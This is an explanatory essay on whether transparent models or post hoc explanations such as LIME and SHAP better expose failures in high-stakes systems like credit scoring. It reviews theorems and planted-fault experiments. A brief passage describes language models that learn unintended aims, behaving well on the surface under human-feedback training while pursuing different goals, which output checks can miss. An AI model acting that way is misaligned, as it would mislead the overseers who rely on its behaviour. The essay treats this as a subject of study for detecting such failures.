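# Transparent by design or explained afterwards: which catches more failures in high-stakes models?

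## What is the difference between a transparent model and an explained one?

A predictive model is a formula or program that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay or which word comes next in a sentence. Developers rarely write the formula themselves. They choose its general form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in it until the output fits a large set of past cases. Some of the resulting models are small enough to print on a card. A large language model, the type of network behind chatbots, has billions of these numbers, and the people who trained it cannot tell why it produced a given sentence just by reading them.

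People responsible for decisions based on a model can learn how it works in two ways. They can insist on built-in transparency, which means the model's structure or training makes the computation behind its output readable without a second model to explain it. Or they can accept a black box and rely on post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for anyone to follow and a function that its owner keeps secret.

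Other writers use different terms for this distinction, and not consistently. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) collect published definitions of "interpretability" and "explainability" in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*. Some of the scholars they quote treat the two as synonyms, while Rudin treats them as opposites.

### Who oversees a model

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce its risks. They expect oversight to have several layers. A radiologist corrects one AI-written report before it does harm, developers study the record over many cases and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce law and contract.

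In a bank, a developer builds the credit model and a validator tests it, ideally before anyone uses it. A loan officer uses the output, and a regulator examines the bank. The applicant has no oversight role but may be the only person who knows that her file is wrong.

US bank regulators rely mainly on the validator. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, recommends "effective challenge": critical analysis by experts with enough skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. The guidance is not binding, does not cover generative AI, and does not favor either transparent or explained models. When validators cannot practically evaluate a model's theoretical construction, they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

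The EU's AI Act goes further. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable its overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. This wording also allows either a readable model or a black box with explanation tools. Systems that judge a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but lawmakers have postponed the rules for them to 2 December 2027, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by the leasing trade body Leaseurope.

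### One applicant, two routes

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three variables and lends to anyone with at least 60 points. Ana, an applicant, has missed one payment, uses 80 percent of her card limit and opened her first account six years ago.

| Variable | Points available | Ana | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | none: 40; one: 20; two or more: 0 | one | 20 |
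| Share of card limit in use | under 30%: 30; 30–70%: 15; over 70%: 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Age of oldest account | over 10 years: 30; 3–10 years: 20; under 3 years: 5 | 6 years | 20 |
| Total | | | 40 |

The lender turns her down, and anyone who has the scorecard can redo the sum and work out what would have changed the answer. If the missed payment is a clerical error, correcting it lifts her score to 60 and she gets the loan. Paying her credit card down to half its limit would leave her at 55, which is still too low. A validator can see that income plays no part, and can ask why going from 70 to 71 percent of the limit should lower the score by 15 points. The scorecard is a small additive model, which means its score is a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable or pair of variables.

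Suppose a second lender scores Ana's application with a model that combines 400 variables in thousands of branching rules. It also gives her 40 points against a threshold of 60. Nobody can follow the computation, so the lender uses a separate method to estimate how much each variable mattered (SHAP and LIME are the best known). The refusal letter then lists the top-ranked variables: high card use, a missed payment, and several recent applications for credit.

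Those reasons may be right, but Ana cannot add them up or tell from the letter whether correcting the missed payment would get her the loan. The lender could find out in a second, without needing an explanation, by changing that entry and running the model again. Some of the benefit that people tend to credit to readability comes from having access to the model.

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes, and its coverage is the share of the model's output that it accounts for. If the three printed reasons account for 12 of the 20 points by which Ana fell short, the list covers 60 percent of the shortfall, however faithful it is about those 12. The scorecard's explanation is completely faithful and covers the whole score, because it is the same sum that the model computes.

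Older research has a similar pair of terms, soundness and completeness, which *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". Authors use the terms slightly differently. In *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), for example, completeness is how well an explanation carries over to similar cases. It is not obvious whether people need soundness or completeness more. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment with a recommender system in which complete but partly incorrect explanations improved users' understanding more than correct but partial ones, though with some loss of trust. A bad recommendation does little harm, but a false reason for a loan refusal can lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

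### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, describes an explanation of this sort as a second model that should reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, the lender could use the readable model and throw the original away. An explanation that agrees with the black box in only 90 percent of cases misdescribes the other 10 percent, and a person given one explanation cannot tell whether it is accurate. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models wherever these predict as well as black boxes.

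Even an explanation that matched a model's outputs could be wrong about how the model works, because two models can agree on nearly every case and use different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a score that never takes race as an input could produce the same pattern. Her objection is only to the inference about how COMPAS computes its scores. An outcome audit (a check of outputs against real results or across groups) can still measure any difference in how the score treats Black and white defendants, without explaining how the model works.

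She therefore proposes a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The dilemma overlooks explanations that are true but partial. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, give the counterfactual as an example. A separate method can produce the statement "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified", which can be exactly right about the model, though it covers only one case. Rudin answers that partial explanations often leave out what the reader needs. She shows heat maps of the regions of a dog photograph that influenced an image classifier. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same,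 so a viewer learns which regions influenced the network but not how it used them.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) state that complaint mathematically in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions that the black box might be, given what the reader already knows about it. Let A be those that give the same output for Ana, and B those in A that would also yield the same explanation. The explanation is informative if Rad(B) < Rad(A), where Rad is Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a set of functions can fit random noise. Suppose the explanation is the slope of the score at Ana's file, and the reader knows only that the function is smooth enough to have slopes. Learning the slope rules out many candidates, but the rest can vary as much as before everywhere else, so the complexity does not fall. Several common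 methods fail this way. They become informative once the developer vouches for something more, for example that the function changes only gently or that the explanation also holds for applicants close to Ana.

This result is stronger than Rudin's but narrower. It concerns explanations of single decisions on tabular data, and it measures what they reveal about the function as a whole. Ana may not care about the whole function, and a true counterfactual about her own file is useful to her even when it is uninformative by the theorem's standard. It is much less useful to a validator, who has to judge how the model will treat everyone else.

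Rudin's rule also depends on its condition about accuracy. She has worked on many high-stakes applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, and reports finding none that needed a black box. She makes this claim most firmly for tables of meaningful variables. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agrees with her but adds that the accuracy claim needs testing. The claim looks weaker for language. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that models with built-in interpretability typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. Where the accuracy claim fails, her doubts about explanations still apply, but her rule can no longer be used to choose which model to deploy.

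### Where the line blurs

A card with three variables is easy to understand. With 300, a reader could still inspect every step, but nobody could hold the whole in mind. Sokol and Vogt make this point about decision trees, which sort cases by a branching series of questions. A small tree is readable, but a very large one becomes so only when someone extracts the few rules that apply to the case at hand, which is itself a step after training. Partly for this reason, they find "ante-hoc", the usual label for transparent models, ambiguous. Some writers use it to mean a model whose form respects what experts know about the domain, while others mean a model that people can understand and seldom specify which people. Even a readable tree misleads some readers. When researchers asked users to pick the most important variable in a tree, they tended to choose the one at the top, which is not necessarily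 correct. Additive models lose less readability as they grow, because a reader can study one contribution at a time.

A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Based on the documentation for COMPAS, Rudin thinks the model would be interpretable if its owner published it. So a formula that is transparent to the vendor's staff can still be a black box to the defendant.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's internal values and weights to work out how it computes its outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat this research as separate from both models that are interpretable by design and methods that trace single decisions to inputs. Most of it is still post hoc in the sense used here, because researchers apply separate tools to a finished network. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026)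 also classify it as post hoc in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. One advantage over a list of top reasons is that researchers can test an explanation by changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that success with such methods is possible, not guaranteed, because standard training rewards only prediction and creates no readable variables tied to it.

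Some researchers train networks to be easier to separate into parts, and these networks count as transparent. Gao and colleagues distinguish transparent models from explained ones by whether the readable parts are used in the computation, so that changing them changes the output. In an ordinary network, changing any neuron that contributes to the output already does this, so the harder requirement is that the parts be readable.

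### Five kinds of failure

Catching a failure means finding it in time to act. Gaube and colleagues note that acting requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it, so a discovery by someone without that power counts only if it reaches someone who has it. Failures vary considerably, and so does how much seeing inside the model can help catch them.

The simplest failure is wrong data about a person. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 percent, compared with about 3 percent for a three-entry scorecard. The scorecard does better because it has fewer entries. A readable model with 130 entries would have just as many typing errors, and its only advantage would be that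 people could trace how each entry affected the score.

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Testing on more photographs like these will not expose the shortcut, because the fingers are in those pictures too. Looking inside the model is most useful for finding failures of this kind.

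A model with a wrong or unfair target may predict that target very well, but the target is a poor stand-in for what matters. Recidivism scores, for example, predict arrest, and arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. The formula can look normal, so to notice the problem a reader has to ask where the outcome data came from. A transparent model prompts that question only if the contributions of its variables look strange enough to someone who knows the field.

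Some models fail because conditions change after training. Rudin warns that new X-ray equipment can substantially lower the accuracy of a diagnostic model. An overseer can often detect such a failure without examining the model's inner workings, by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, which bank regulators call outcomes analysis. This can be slow, since a lender may wait a year or more to learn who defaulted.

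The last is an unintended aim learned in training. Developers reward language models for good behaviour, but more than one underlying aim can produce that behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, observe that training on human feedback can make a model behave well on the surface without guaranteeing that it has adopted the values behind that behaviour. An overseer who checks only outputs would notice nothing wrong until the intended and learned aims led to different behaviour. A scorecard cannot fail this way because it only adds points. The long record from lending and insurance therefore provides evidence about data errors, shortcuts, targets and changed conditions, but hardly any about unintended aims, for which the evidence has to come from large networks.

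## How do after-the-fact explanations work, and how do they go wrong?

The lender that scored Ana on 400 variables needed a separate method to produce the reasons in its refusal letter. Most such methods change the inputs, run the model again and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internals. Researchers call the result an attribution when it gives each input a number for its share in the prediction.

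### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which imitates the black box with a simple model that only has to match it near one case. One example in the paper is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. To explain the label on one post, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple sum to the classifier's outputs, in which each of a few words (ten, say) adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Copies that keep most of the post count for more in the fit. These amounts are the explanation. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

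LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the black box, π measures how close each copy is to the original, L is g's error in imitating f (with close copies counting most), and Ω is a penalty for g's complexity.

The newsgroup classifier correctly labeled 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages collected elsewhere, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. Testing on more posts from the same newsgroups would not have revealed this shortcut.

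The fitted sum can be faithful only if the model behaves roughly like a sum near the case being explained. The pieces must also be able to represent what the model responds to. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, greying out patches will not reveal that reason.

### SHAP: dividing up a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took SHAP from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output. SHAP starts from the average, reveals the inputs one at a time, and notes how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For a model with n inputs, the credit of input i is

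φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only the Shapley values have three properties. The first two are that the credits add up to the gap and that a missing input gets no credit. The third is that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit does not fall. The theorem takes v as given, so the answer is unique only after someone has decided how the model should handle an unknown input.

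In an additive model, SHAP credits each input with its contribution minus that input's average contribution, provided that SHAP fills in the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. If applicants earn an average of 30 points for their payment record and Ana earns 20, her record gets −10. SHAP therefore adds little to a scorecard that the reader can already see.

Saliency maps are attributions for images, drawn as heat maps. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often all black, to the real image.

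### Two right answers for one case

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a tiny model in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to show how much depends on the unknown inputs. In a version of their example, two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model outputs 10 times the first input and ignores the second. The average output is 5 and the output for (1,1) is 10, so SHAP has 5 points to divide between the two inputs.

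| What is known | Expected output, filling in from correlations | Expected output, filling in independently |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| First input is 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second input is 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Both are 1 | 10 | 10 |

If SHAP fills in hidden inputs using their correlations, whichever input it reveals first raises the expected output from 5 to 10, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a credit of 2.5. If SHAP fills in hidden inputs independently, revealing the second input never changes the expected output, so the first input gets a credit of 5 and the second gets 0.

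Both answers follow the rules. The equal split describes how much a person learns about the output from being told each input. The 5 and 0 describe what would happen if someone changed one input and left the other alone. Janzing and colleagues argue that only independent filling-in explains a model, because the other version can credit an input that the model never uses. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP using the correlations and treated independence as a shortcut for computing it. According to Günther and colleagues, people mainly use the independent version.

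Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between independent and correlation-based rankings should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub and let simulated applicants set their top-ranked variables to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the applicants followed the independent ranking. In a second test, on gene data from leukaemia patients, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and the correlation-based ranking recovered more of them.

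Ana needs the independent version because she wants to know what to change. An auditor who suspects that other variables are standing in for race might prefer the version that uses correlations, which can give credit to a variable the developer left out. Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find these stand-ins. An auditor who took the credit as proof that the model uses race as an input would repeat the mistake that Rudin saw in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

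### Inputs that never occur

Filling in values independently runs the model on combinations such as (1,0) that never occur. In a credit table, it might pair a 20-year-old applicant with a 25-year-old account. Accuracy tests cannot show whether the model's output for such an applicant makes sense.

Suppose three models output 10 times the first input, 10 times the second, and 10 times their product. They agree on the only two cases that can arise, giving 0 for (0,0) and 10 for (1,1). Yet for (1,1), independent SHAP credits the two inputs with 5 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 5 in the second, and 2.5 each in the third. Günther and colleagues use a similar setting, with data only on the diagonal of a grid, to show that SHAP values can depend on a model's outputs away from the data and then reveal nothing about its behaviour on real cases.

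The models do differ at (1,0), so I would not call those three attributions wrong. The difference matters once the model is used on cases where one input appears without the other, which is how a shortcut fails. Fingers and fish appeared together in the anglers' photographs, and a model that relies on fingers will fail on a fish in a tank. An overseer looking for shortcuts therefore has a reason to test unusual combinations of inputs.

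### When methods disagree

Two explanation methods can rank the inputs of the same prediction differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this problem and reports that 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed had run into it in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that they then have little evidence about which explanation to trust. It proposes training the network so that the explanations agree more. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, would rather build neural networks that need no separate explanation.

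Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things, as the two versions of SHAP do. Agreement is only weak evidence that the explanations are correct, since two methods can share a flaw. The practical danger is that a lender with several methods to choose from can give whichever reasons it likes best. A dishonest provider can also manipulate explanations to hide what the model does.

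Other critics doubt that Shapley values measure importance at all. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and needs all of its conditions to do so. It proves that, for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, Shapley values give irrelevant inputs more credit than relevant ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using Shapley values outside narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning.

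### What the theorems rule out

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone and gives Ana 40 points when the average is 50. SHAP must attribute the whole −10 difference to her income, because the model uses nothing else. The attribution is the same whether the score rises or falls with income at her level, so she cannot tell from it whether earning more would help.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem persists with many inputs. Their theorem has three conditions:

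- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the credits add up to the gap between the output and its average. It is also linear, meaning that in a sum of one-variable functions each variable gets the credit it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both.
- The input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline data include some values outside the range that interests the user.
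- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Under these conditions, nobody can reliably tell from the attribution whether the output rises, falls or stays the same as the input increases. Formally, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, which is no better than random guessing. For example, a test guaranteed to catch 80 percent of models whose output falls cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 80 percent on models whose output rises. The proof keeps the model fixed near the case being explained and changes it far away, so that the average gives the input any chosen attribution.

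The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the family, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all of them. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tables but no better than guessing on the images.

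The theorem does not cover linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. For very small changes to an input, the plain gradient is reliable, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times to answer it. Their example tests whether an X-ray model responds to ten pixels of a watermark. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 percent of the models that respond noticeably, with no false alarms. Ana's question about one missed payment takes a single run, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

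Günther and colleagues define an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models the reader still considers possible, and they derive a related result from this definition. They assume bounded outputs, data spread over the input space, and explanations computed without error.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the gradient and its rate of change have known limits |
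| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer case would get a different decision |
| Rule that holds for most of the cases it covers | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |

A developer can also make a gradient informative by guaranteeing that it changes only gradually around the case, as long as gradients have a known limit everywhere. Counterfactual software seldom offers the guarantee in the table because it looks for a nearby case with a different outcome and may miss a closer one.

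An explanation can be accurate but still "uninformative" in the theorem's sense. SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged, although its credits match the model's contributions exactly. An "informative" explanation may not be useful, since any drop in complexity counts, however small. Validators can still apply the theorem by asking developers for a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanations.

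### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can also build a fault into a model on purpose and see whether explanations expose it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

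In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried four kinds of fault on image networks. For the first, they placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it labelled 97 percent of empty scenes with the matching animal. Maps from fifteen attribution methods scored 0.78 to 0.98 for similarity to a reference map of the background, where 1 means identical. Against a stricter reference that gave no weight to the animal, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

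The other faults were harder to see:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels. Maps for a mislabelled picture looked much like maps from a network that had learned the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.
- **Damaged weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods drew almost the same maps as before, so those maps could not have depended much on what the upper layers had learned.
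- **Unfamiliar inputs.** Networks trained on entirely different pictures sometimes produced maps that looked right to the eye, though for most methods the ranking of the pixels had little in common.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the model that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the method. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because they saw wrong predictions.

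In all of these background tests, someone already knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations without that advantage in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the images in one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10 percent.

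When the tag was in the picture, the maps from faulty networks mostly highlighted it, scoring 0.47 to 0.88 for similarity to the ideal map. But maps from sound networks highlighted it too, scoring 0.41 to 0.81, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the network used it. Guided Backpropagation scored highest on the faulty networks but also gave the most false alarms, which is consistent with its insensitivity to a network's weights. No method reliably revealed the blur.

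On pictures without the tag, maps from faulty and sound networks differed quite a lot for three of the four methods, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. This difference would help an engineer who had a sound network for comparison, but one with only the faulty network would see a somewhat unusual map and no tag.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate the models. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants gave the faulty model a median of 4 out of 5 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw explanations. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for only one method, TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "tag".

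### Where explanations pass

Defenders of these methods reply that faithfulness can be measured and that a method that fails at one task may still work for others. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words a correct explanation should include. LIME identified more than 90 percent of them. This test works only on models that people can already understand without LIME, but LIME can also measure how closely its simple model matches a black box near the case being explained, and an overseer can ask for that figure.

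*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds directly to the 2022 study. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may succeed. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that results from planted faults might not carry over to real debugging. Such tests could overstate how well explanations work, because a hospital tag is easier to see than most real shortcuts. They could also understate it, because an engineer who knows the hospital may have better guesses about what to look for.

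Which cases are explained probably matters as much as which method is used. In the wolf experiment, the students saw a husky in snow, which exposed the shortcut. An engineer who looks only at untagged X-rays would not discover that a model relies on the tag. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure that picks a small, varied set of cases whose explanations cover the most important inputs. The procedure helped people without machine-learning training choose the better of two newsgroup classifiers, even though the worse one had the higher test score.

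Most of this evidence comes from tables, short texts and image networks far smaller than a current language model. The impossibility theorem applies to large networks that meet its conditions, but the error rates measured in the experiments may not carry over to them. An attribution for a language model can at best show which words of a prompt influenced the answer. Two models with different aims could be influenced by the same words, so researchers looking for unintended aims also study the numbers computed inside the network. One method uses sparse autoencoders, which represent those numbers with a small number of active features.

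## How are transparent models built, and do they predict less well?

A lender can read a scorecard like Ana's without LIME or SHAP. Whether the lender loses money by using a transparent model depends a good deal on the kind of model. Transparent models range from a single rule to a sum of several dozen curves, and on credit data the differences in accuracy among them are larger than the difference between the best of them and a black box.

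### Scorecards

To build a scorecard, a developer cuts each variable into ranges, so that "oldest account under 3 years" becomes a yes-or-no input. Training then finds the points for each input that best fit past outcomes. In the usual version, logistic regression, the points add up to the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. To keep the card short, the developer can penalise large points and minimise

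prediction error + λ × Σ |βⱼ|

where βⱼ is the number of points for input j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, called LASSO, pushes many of the points to exactly zero, and those inputs drop off the card. The developer can round the rest to whole numbers or use a slower method that searches for good whole-number cards directly.

Lenders usually also want the card to be monotonic, which means that predicted risk never falls as a risk factor gets worse. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) ensures this by using overlapping ranges and forbidding negative points. Suppose an oldest account under 10 years adds 0.3 to the risk score and one under 3 years adds another 0.4. Ana, at six years, gets 0.3, and a newcomer, who falls in both ranges, gets 0.7. An older account can never raise the predicted risk, whatever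 points the model learns in training.

### Short decision trees

The standard way to grow a decision tree is greedy, choosing the best question at each step. The procedure tries every possible question and measures how mixed the resulting groups are, usually with the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of a group with outcome k. If 50 of 100 past borrowers defaulted, the impurity before any question is 0.5. If 32 of the 40 borrowers with a missed payment defaulted, and 18 of the 60 without one, the two groups have impurities of 0.32 and 0.42, or 0.38 on average after weighting by size. The procedure keeps the question that lowers this average most, then repeats the search within each group. It never revisits earlier questions, so it can miss a tree whose first question lowers impurity only a little but leads to much better second questions.

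Optimal trees avoid this by choosing all the questions together, using software that searches for the best whole tree of a limited size. The search slows down quickly as trees get deeper, because the number of quantities to solve for grows exponentially with depth. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that one such method took about 100 times as long to train as the greedy kind. Its trees were considerably smaller, though the greedy ones predicted slightly better. "Optimal" means best on the training data under a chosen penalty for size, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions on new cases. Some recent versions use a black-box model to speed up the search, which seems harmless because the finished tree is just as readable.

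### Additive models with learned curves

A scorecard's steps are crude, as Ana's validator noticed when one percentage point of card use cost 15 points. An additive model can replace the steps with curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each fᵢ is a curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a selected pair. The most widely tested version is the explainable boosting machine. Its curves start flat. Training fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using one variable, adds a small fraction of that tree to the variable's curve, and moves on to the next variable. After thousands of rounds, it does the same for the pairs that reduce the remaining error most. The whole model can be shown as one graph per variable and one heat map per pair.

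Suppose the curve for the average age of a borrower's accounts falls steadily, as expected, except at seven years, where it jumps from −0.1 to +0.4. The jump multiplies the odds of default by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A validator who sees the bump can look up how many past borrowers it is based on. If there were only a dozen, and seven defaulted, the bump is probably noise, and she can flatten that stretch of the curve by hand. The edit changes scores only for applicants whose accounts average about seven years, by an amount she knows exactly.

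She could also retrain the model with the curve constrained to fall. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a fuller account of the same credit model, warns that without such constraints a longer credit history can raise the predicted risk, and finds that adding them did not reduce the model's accuracy. Retraining is usually safer than editing the curve by hand, because the other curves were fitted alongside the bump and may partly compensate for it. But the bump can reappear in the curve of a related variable if that variable carries the same pattern.

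Spotting errors this way requires the reader to know roughly what the curve should look like. Readers may mistake a false bump in an unfamiliar variable's curve for a discovery, and they can also smooth away a real effect. Some odd curves reflect how people were treated rather than chance, as in a well-known pneumonia model where asthma seemed to protect patients.

### FICO's home-equity challenge

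In 2018 FICO, whose credit score most large US lenders use, ran a public contest for accurate and explainable credit models. It released records of 10,459 people who had opened a home-equity line of credit, a loan secured on the part of a house that the borrower owns outright. Entrants had 23 variables to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. FICO judged entries partly on how useful their explanations were to a data scientist.

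Most of the contestants were expected to explain a black box, but Chen, Lin and their colleagues, a team based largely at Duke University that included Rudin, submitted a transparent model, which won a separate recognition award. They sorted the 23 variables into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. A small scorecard turns each group into a probability of default, and a weighted sum of the ten probabilities gives the final score. The model is slightly looser than a strictly additive one, because up to four variables are combined within a group. The team reported that its accuracy, averaged over five random splits of the data, matched that of neural networks.

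Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, later ran the Duke model against others on the same data and concluded that a neural network beat it. Their figures, from five rounds of training on 80 percent of the records and testing on the rest, include the following:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, inputs recoded by past default rates | 74.75 | 81.40 |
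| Duke's model | 74.12 | 81.01 |
| Neural network, inputs as yes-or-no categories | 74.10 | 80.59 |
| Random forest (140 trees that vote) | 73.77 | 79.82 |
| Shallow optimal tree | 72.28 | 74.18 |
| Two rules | 70.92 | 70.62 |
| One rule | 70.71 | 70.64 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who paid, so 50 percent is guessing.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. The neural network's lead over Duke's model is 0.63 points, or about 12 people in a test set of 1,973, and each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Recoding the inputs changed the neural network's accuracy by as much as that lead. The Duke team had given every competing model the same carefully binned inputs, and *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* reports that all the models then performed similarly.

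The loss of 2.5 to 4 points in the later study applies only to the shallow tree and the rules. Its size also depends on the measure. The single rule trails the best network by 4 points in accuracy but by almost 11 in AUC, because a yes-or-no rule cannot rank people who receive the same result. A lender that sets interest rates by risk needs that ranking, but one that only accepts or refuses applicants may not.

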